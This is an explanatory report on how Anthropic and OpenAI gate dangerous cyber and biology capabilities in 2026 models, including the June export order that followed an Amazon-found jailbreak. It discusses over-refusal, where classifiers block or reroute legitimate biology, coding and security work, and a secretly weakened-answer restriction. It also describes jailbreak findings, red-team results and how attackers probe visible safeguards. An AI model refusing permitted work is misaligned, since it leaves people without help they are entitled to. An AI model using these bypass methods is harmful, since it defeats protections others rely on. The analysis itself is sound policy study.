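Complaints came quickly from people who worked in the blocked fields. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics, which defenders do after an attack. Researchers also complained that the biology and cyber classifiers flagged harmless prompts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards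 "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These individual reports can't establish a rate, but they are consistent with Anthropic's average.

Suppose biologists account for 2% of sessions, and a fallback is triggered in 90% of their sessions but only 1% of everyone else's. Fallbacks would then occur in about 2.8% of all sessions, with 1.8% coming from biologists and about 1% from everyone else. Anthropic could truthfully report that 97% of sessions ran without a fallback, even though biologists lost the model they had chosen in nine out of ten of their sessions.

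In August, Anthropic acknowledged that even after the 85% reduction, Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The update mostly helped students, clinicians, and people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results. In September, the company repeated the 85% figure but applied it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Anthropic doesn't count most of the professionals' loss as false positives. It counts a false positive only when the classifier blocks a request it wasn't intended to block, and Anthropic does intend to block dual-use research. So the error rate doesn't include a vaccine scientist whose legitimate question goes to Opus 5. A calculation of value kept would have to include that scientist's loss, even though the block was intended.

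The loss to outside scientists may be large. Anthropic reported at launch that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that nine of the 14 proteins they targeted had yielded strong candidates. This is a company's account of its own staff using its own product. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented more such results, obtained partly with Mythos models, but noted that the company's most capable model still blocked life science research tasks.

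Fallback can also complicate research that uses Fable 5. A scientist who repeats an analysis may get an answer from a different model because a small change in wording triggered the classifier. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers record the exact model, the time and any fallback, which they can do because users see the switch.

### A restriction that users could not see

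At launch, Anthropic did not notify users when their requests triggered another of Fable 5's restrictions, though it described the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. The restriction applied to people developing advanced AI models, such as those building systems to train a model across many machines or designing AI chips. Anthropic was concerned that its models could now speed up AI development.

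Fable 5 would answer such a request less well than it could, instead of handing it to Opus. The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists three techniques for this. Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model read it. It could also use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters.

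Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to a personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, the system card adds that this traffic came mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the real share may be much lower. Still, this is another case where a few users may lose a lot even though the overall share is tiny.

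Protests began within hours. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Critics also feared that the policy would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing public-interest research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

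They had a good argument. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it and build on it, and end up worse off than if the model had refused and they could have tried another tool. Someone measuring the model's abilities can't tell whether a low score reflects a real limit or a hidden restriction. Any user might wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, so the practice could damage trust well beyond 0.03% of traffic.

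Anthropic apologised by the next day and promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cyber and biology, and developers using the API would see the reason for a refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction. The change also did not address the objection from Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

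In its statement, Anthropic defended its reasons for hiding the safeguards but accepted that it had made the wrong choice. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a forbidden request until the notice no longer appears. A hidden safeguard gives them no such signal, so the developer can aim it at a narrow set of requests. Because a visible one must also catch the reworded versions, it needs a wider safety margin and blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic expected more false positives after making the safeguards visible, according to the fuller text reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

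This trade-off is plausible, but the secrecy had limits. Anthropic had announced the restriction publicly, and a competent AI developer could have compared Fable 5's answers with Opus 4.8's and noticed when the supposedly better model did worse. Anthropic had also chosen visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity from the start, even though it thought misuse in those areas could be catastrophic.

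### Vetting and data retention

Anthropic has two vetted-access programmes for professionals who need the blocked capabilities. The Cyber Verification Program originally gave security workers reduced safeguards on certain Opus and Sonnet models, and is broadly similar to an OpenAI scheme. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets biologists use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. It lifts only the restrictions in their field, so someone who stole a biologist's account would not also get the model's hacking abilities.

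Vetting took time to set up. At launch, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. In September, nearly three months after launch, it announced that it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a group of US organisations. By November, organisations could apply to both programmes for access to the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Until scientists pass the checks, they miss out on whatever value Mythos might have for their work, even if Anthropic reports few false positives for everyone else.

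Anthropic also offers some of the cyber capability without vetting each user. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers on the Enterprise plan can use it even if they are outside the verification programme, but it gives them access to the model only through a tool built for defence. The tool suits routine code checking better than work such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a client's systems to find weaknesses and needs much more freedom.

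The split also had a drawback for customers who never asked about biology or hacking. Anthropic required that all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, be stored with it for 30 days, even when a customer reached the model through another company's cloud service. It wanted the records to help it catch attackers who spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking requests, and to find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

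This was a substantial change for a bank or hospital that had used Claude under an agreement to store nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for business customers, closely linked safety monitoring to the possibility that governments might see the data. The rule could therefore make the model harder to adopt even for a company whose requests never triggered a classifier.

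Anthropic relaxed the rule in September after customers complained. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs on the requests and answers, but by default the customer's staff carry out any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which presumably made it harder for Anthropic to detect attacks spread over many requests. In November Anthropic still required 30-day retention by default for Mythos 5.2, but eligible members of the cyber programme who already had a no-retention agreement could keep it until the new system was ready.

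## An order to exclude foreigners that took the model from everyone

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to keep both models from foreigners. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. This was a partial withdrawal for Claude as a whole, but anyone who had chosen Fable 5 lost it completely for almost three weeks.

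### From the warning to the return

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity help. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June, on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

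On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

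On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and government agencies. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and to other companies' cloud services soon afterwards.

### Why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export controls, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Geoblocking would not have been enough, because a user's internet address may show her location but not her nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

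Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that requests also arrive through APIs, companies' internal tools and autonomous agents. A foreign employee may use the model through such a system without logging in to Claude.

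Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of them foreign, and its software sends all their requests through one Anthropic account. Anthropic sees a single customer, so it can exclude the 50 foreigners only by cutting off the other 950 too.

A developer that can't reliably tell which users it must exclude has to either let some of them through or block other people too. The threat of prosecution made letting even a few through risky for Anthropic. A nationality check that caught 99% of foreign users would still have missed 10,000 out of every million of them.

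Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that Anthropic could have avoided the general suspension if it had been able to bar non-US citizens and show that its customers could do the same. To do that, it would have needed citizenship details for its subscribers and its customers' employees, which is a lot of personal data to collect. The cloud companies that resell its models would also have had to enforce the rule. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous, and the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5.

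The permission of 26 June covered the listed organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Lutnick's terms, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic knows which organisations it serves, even if it doesn't know which of their employees is using the model, so it could restore access without checking anyone's nationality.

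Technical limits may not fully explain the shutdown. Officials had already asked Anthropic to take the models down, so the result was close to what they wanted. Reddie also suggests that switching off access may have served a political purpose. One account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames haste and personality differences for the use of a "blunt instrument" instead of a "scalpel". But even a carefully planned ban on foreign users would have had the same problem of identifying them.

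### Was the order warranted?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reported that a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

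Officials had reason to take a jailbreak of Fable 5 seriously, because only its safeguards keep Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency reportedly replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Democratic Senator Mark Kelly supported the administration's action.

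The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to suspicions that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had angered officials by adding about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after they had approved it. If these reports are right, a better safeguard on Fable 5 would have addressed only part of the government's concern.

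Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the results as a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later tested this claim against Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If a Chinese model could produce the same results, keeping Fable 5 from China's military would have done little to prevent this kind of help.

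Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shown her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though it isn't clear how many of them had seen the report.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what other models could provide, but its tests did not establish how much further a determined attacker could have taken the technique. The NSA's reported finding was about whether someone could remove the safeguards. Anthropic had already acknowledged that some jailbreaks would get through and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Requiring withdrawal after any jailbreak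 would therefore rule out almost every advanced model.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's claim that this jailbreak was minor, although much of that evidence comes from the company's own tests. Officials' public statements included no technical results showing that the technique reached abilities unique to Mythos. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic responded responsibly on 12 June, because officials describe hours of pleading, while the company's side describes a sudden deadline with no explanation.

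Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked for the missing evidence in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the Commerce Department had tested them to the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. He also said that it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed the underlying powers for publicly accessible AI systems.

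### The price of return

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained another safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure applies only to that one technique, so it doesn't measure how often other jailbreaks succeed.

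The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Fable 5 already had a wide safety margin, and Anthropic considered the behaviour in Amazon's report a borderline case, so blocking it moved the limit of what the classifier allows closer to ordinary programming.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, but in Anthropic's tests Opus 4.8 had found the same flaws. If those tests were representative, the change made Fable 5 less useful to programmers while leaving the same help available from Opus 4.8. The new classifier offers more protection if attackers could have developed the technique into a way to reach Mythos's stronger abilities, as officials feared.

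Within days, some users complained that coding was more restricted and that basic biology questions were being blocked, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The biology complaints may have had little to do with the new classifier, because Fable 5 had blocked most biology from the start. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would now go to Opus 4.8 and promised to improve the classifier.

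Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary system for sharing models before release. But Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A company that has seen a competitor lose its best model overnight may not feel free to decline such a review.

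### What customers lost and where they went

Most businesses probably lost little, because they'd had only three days to start using Fable 5. Forrester judged that few had built it into their products or services. But some early users had their work interrupted. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot lost the model at once, and sessions already running began to fail. The same order a year later could have disrupted far more businesses.

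The organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems may have lost more. Fable 5 blocks much of the security work they needed, and Opus 4.8 is less capable. Selected American organisations waited two weeks for Mythos 5 to return. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access for its other partners, including those abroad.

Opus 4.8 was the most obvious substitute for Fable 5, since customers could reach it through the same service. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that American companies' use of Chinese AI also surged in June, but that some of the Chinese models cost as little as a twentieth of the price of Mythos. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its AI work to Chinese models because of rising fees.

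The suspension can't explain all of this shift. Fortune (2026) found that in the week of the order, Chinese companies supplied the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. Anthropic switched off its models only at the end of that week. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that after Fable 5 returned, businesses soon spent more on Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, than on Fable 5. Price evidently mattered more to many of them than having the most capable model.

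### Grading jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Its early draft uses four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
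| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on one software flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted researcher keeps it confidential | It is already public |

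The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 whatever its other scores. Without this rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing useful could score highly because it was public and easy to use. Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to block it.

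Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show why timing matters. It would have been dangerous for a jailbreak to lead a model to the flaw before other tools could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw. A developer could also repeat the assessment as other tools improve, to work out when it no longer needs a restriction.

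On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would be at level 0, because weaker models produced the same results. Someone who believed that it gave access to Mythos's unique abilities would score it much higher. The scale can't settle that disagreement by itself, but it suggests a test that could help, which is to give other models the same tasks and compare the results. It also matters who does the scoring, because Anthropic drafted the criteria soon after its dispute with the government, and a zero for capability gain, the main point in its defence, is enough to end the assessment.

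The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would give the job to the government. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry. The criteria are similar but also include whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout an agent's long task. The paper lists responses of increasing severity: fixing the particular jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off public access.

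Combining the two proposals would give a developer more choices than it had on 12 June. The developer could keep the model online while fixing a narrow jailbreak that gave attackers little added capability. If a jailbreak worked across many kinds of attack but was still confidential, the developer might limit the model to verified users during repairs. It could reserve a full shutdown for a public, easy jailbreak that gave attackers broad abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. But the developer could limit access to verified users only if it had checked their identities before the emergency.

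### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a more formal procedure for a similar decision. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its legal obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to *Article 93*, so the Commission could not yet use it during the June dispute.

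The European Commission's *Article 93* says the Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. Commitments from the provider that address a systemic risk may make further action unnecessary. In June, Anthropic and the government reached a similar agreement only after the models had been offline for more than two weeks. The AI Act also gives providers procedural rights drawn from EU product law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Anthropic says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to use a transparent and fair process set out in law. The European procedure is closer to such a process than a letter that takes effect immediately.

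But Article 93 doesn't guarantee a slow or lenient response. The dialogue is optional. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model doesn't repeat that condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

The European power may also be easier for a developer to apply selectively, because it concerns whether a model is available on the EU market, not each user's nationality. A provider could probably comply by using billing details and geoblocking to withdraw the model from customers in the EU, while a French engineer working in New York kept access. Some people in Europe would evade the block by disguising their location, but being unable to verify users' nationality wouldn't force the provider to switch the model off worldwide.

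## Cyber capabilities for vetted users: OpenAI from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026, four months before the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, OpenAI began checking the identities of people who often used its models for risky cybersecurity work. It did so because its new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, might be good enough at hacking to cause serious harm. Security professionals who proved their identity could keep the full model, while other users whose activity looked dangerous got a weaker one. By November, OpenAI had turned this pilot into a two-tier programme that offered its strongest cyber model only to upper-tier customers.

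### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

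A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to the public. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Under the 2025 text, which did not specify those safeguards, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had worked them out. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

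The framework lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard. If OpenAI can show that the people who get a capability won't use it to cause severe harm, it doesn't have to make the model refuse them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex as a precautionary case

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of hacking ability: solving professional competition puzzles, exploiting flaws in web applications, and carrying out multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three. OpenAI did not regard this as proof that the model had High cyber capability, partly because nobody was defending the simulated network, but it could no longer rule that out. Anthropic had used the same reasoning when it added the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4.

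Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming from the first day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

OpenAI sorted risky requests into three groups. Low-risk dual-use requests have legitimate or educational purposes but could help an attacker. High-risk dual-use requests involve work such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, which security testers also do. The third group is harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or data from other people's systems, which OpenAI trained the model to refuse.

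Any logged-in user could use the high-risk dual-use capabilities by default, but frequent users had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI therefore judged accounts by their behaviour over time, whereas Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 switch models for a single request.

The monitoring works in two stages, like Anthropic's cascade. A fast classifier picks out anything about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides which group it belongs to. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases and probably a much smaller share of dangerous ones, so the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate in real use.

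Skilled attackers could get past this monitor. Red-teamers working with slightly older models spent 1,375 hours on it and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, and it worked on 78% of the test requests when the institute could try each up to 200 times. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the monitor was one of several safeguards, and hundreds of attempts by one user would give the company a chance to notice the account.

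### Requests that went to GPT-5.2

OpenAI rerouted some users to a weaker model. Its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, confirms that automated monitors send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 and may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line programming tool showed a notice of the switch. On 12 February, a subscriber noticed that the tool had slowed down in the afternoon, checked its logs, and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering. He described this on the forum Hacker News in *Ask HN* (2026). OpenAI promised notices in all its programming products within days. Anthropic faced a similar complaint about Fable 5 in June, although OpenAI's logs did record which model had replied.

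OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but its guide does not give the number of users wrongly rerouted. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, counted dozens of reports of false positives on the tool's GitHub page. That is a minimum, because it covers only people who noticed the change and reported it.

Flagging a small share of traffic can still affect many heavy users when flags accumulate against an account. If the monitor wrongly flagged one request in 5,000, a programmer who sent 500 requests a day would collect about three false flags a month. OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, but according to Vaughan, repeated flags could lead the company to reroute all of an account's requests, including those unrelated to security.

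Users who had lost the model could get it back by verifying their identity, and could report mistakes through a feedback command. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, but in the meantime users who had lost access by mistake had to prove they were legitimate. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that OpenAI was using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to take the model away from people who already had it. OpenAI accepted that joining the vetting programme "may not be a good fit for everyone".

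### Getting vetted, step by step

OpenAI launched the programme as Trusted Access for Cyber on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The programme later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products.

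Individuals, companies and governments can apply for access. An administrator must submit a company's application, and firms that sell security services can apply to a separate partner programme. Applicants provide identification and describe their professional work. Under OpenAI's June rules, they may use the models only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, who review code, analyse malware or respond to attacks. Daybreak Red is for people who develop exploits or attack a client's systems with permission, and requires separate approval. OpenAI compared the tiers on an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

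| Access in August 2026 | Model | What OpenAI removes | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | The system that screens cyber requests | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Most of the model's own refusals as well | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol itself to refuse such requests. But the test measures how often a model complies, not how capable it is. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. Blue may therefore be more useful to defenders, and more dangerous if misused, than one would conclude from the 2% result.

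One of OpenAI's examples shows how much it trusts Red users. Someone asks for a program that gets around the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which could let a thief into the victim's online accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helps, although the request doesn't show whether the person is testing a client's defences or robbing someone.

OpenAI keeps monitoring users after approving them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which describes access through the API, approval applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product. OpenAI can suspend access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. Users who don't want to wait out the seven-day period can appeal to its support staff.

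If a company sends all its employees' requests without identifying them individually, the whole company can lose access because of one suspicious employee. If it gives each employee an identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the suspicious employee, after warnings and a human review. Anthropic had no way to separate individuals in June. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from organisations whose data it doesn't keep, presumably because it has less history to examine.

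### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It delayed the release and, as the framework required, tightened controls on its own work with the model. The framework had not specified the Critical safeguards, and OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

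Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test too, and used two zero-days it discovered along the way. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

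OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but limited access to its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Everyone else got a model that refused more requests. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it had flagged as high risk.

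Ordinary users probably lost more with Astra than with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The earlier model's monitors passed suspicious requests to a weaker model, which still answered them. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. It also added a monitor that checks for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. If that monitor intervenes, people using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, but did not estimate how much.

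On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, first for a limited number of Red customers, who must list the internet addresses from which they will use it. OpenAI also classified this model as Critical. It claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch.

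OpenAI has published little about how many people use the programme. In April OpenAI was expanding it to "thousands" of individuals, and in November the company said "thousands" of security professionals were taking part. Neither figure shows how many have Red access or how many applicants OpenAI has turned down. OpenAI also offered financial support, with $10 million in credits in February and $1 billion for defenders on its *Daybreak* page by October.

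### Why check the user instead of the request?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. A classifier given only those words has to block both or help both. An identity check adds information that the request doesn't contain, so vetting suits cybersecurity better than a stricter filter.

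OpenAI also argues that timing matters. It expected many companies to offer models with strong cyber abilities soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. Its own results suggest that the models can help. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google fixed. GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. A search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 potential problems, about $1,270 each.

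OpenAI's own staff obtained these results, so they are better evidence of what the models can do than of how well the vetting programme works. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps and one of the customers OpenAI chose to quote, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that older models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts.

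Another argument for restricting these capabilities is that most people lose little, because an ordinary programmer doesn't need a chain of exploits. This was more convincing for GPT-5.3-Codex, which offered the risky capabilities to every logged-in user until monitoring flagged a problem, than for Astra, whose checks can interrupt unrelated work.

### Small defenders, stolen accounts and the choice of whom to trust

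Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The 2% completion rate supports their complaint, at least for advanced work. A large security firm can get approval for Red and employ people to manage it, but a volunteer who maintains free software may lack both the time and the credentials.

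OpenAI's programme is open to individuals, including Fras, who describes being admitted in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the company also supplies its models to security vendors, so that small businesses can benefit through products they already use. CyberScoop, in *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, considered this approach more open than Anthropic's tightly restricted access to Mythos. OpenAI's approach is more helpful to small organisations that need protection than to independent researchers who need to test an exploit themselves.

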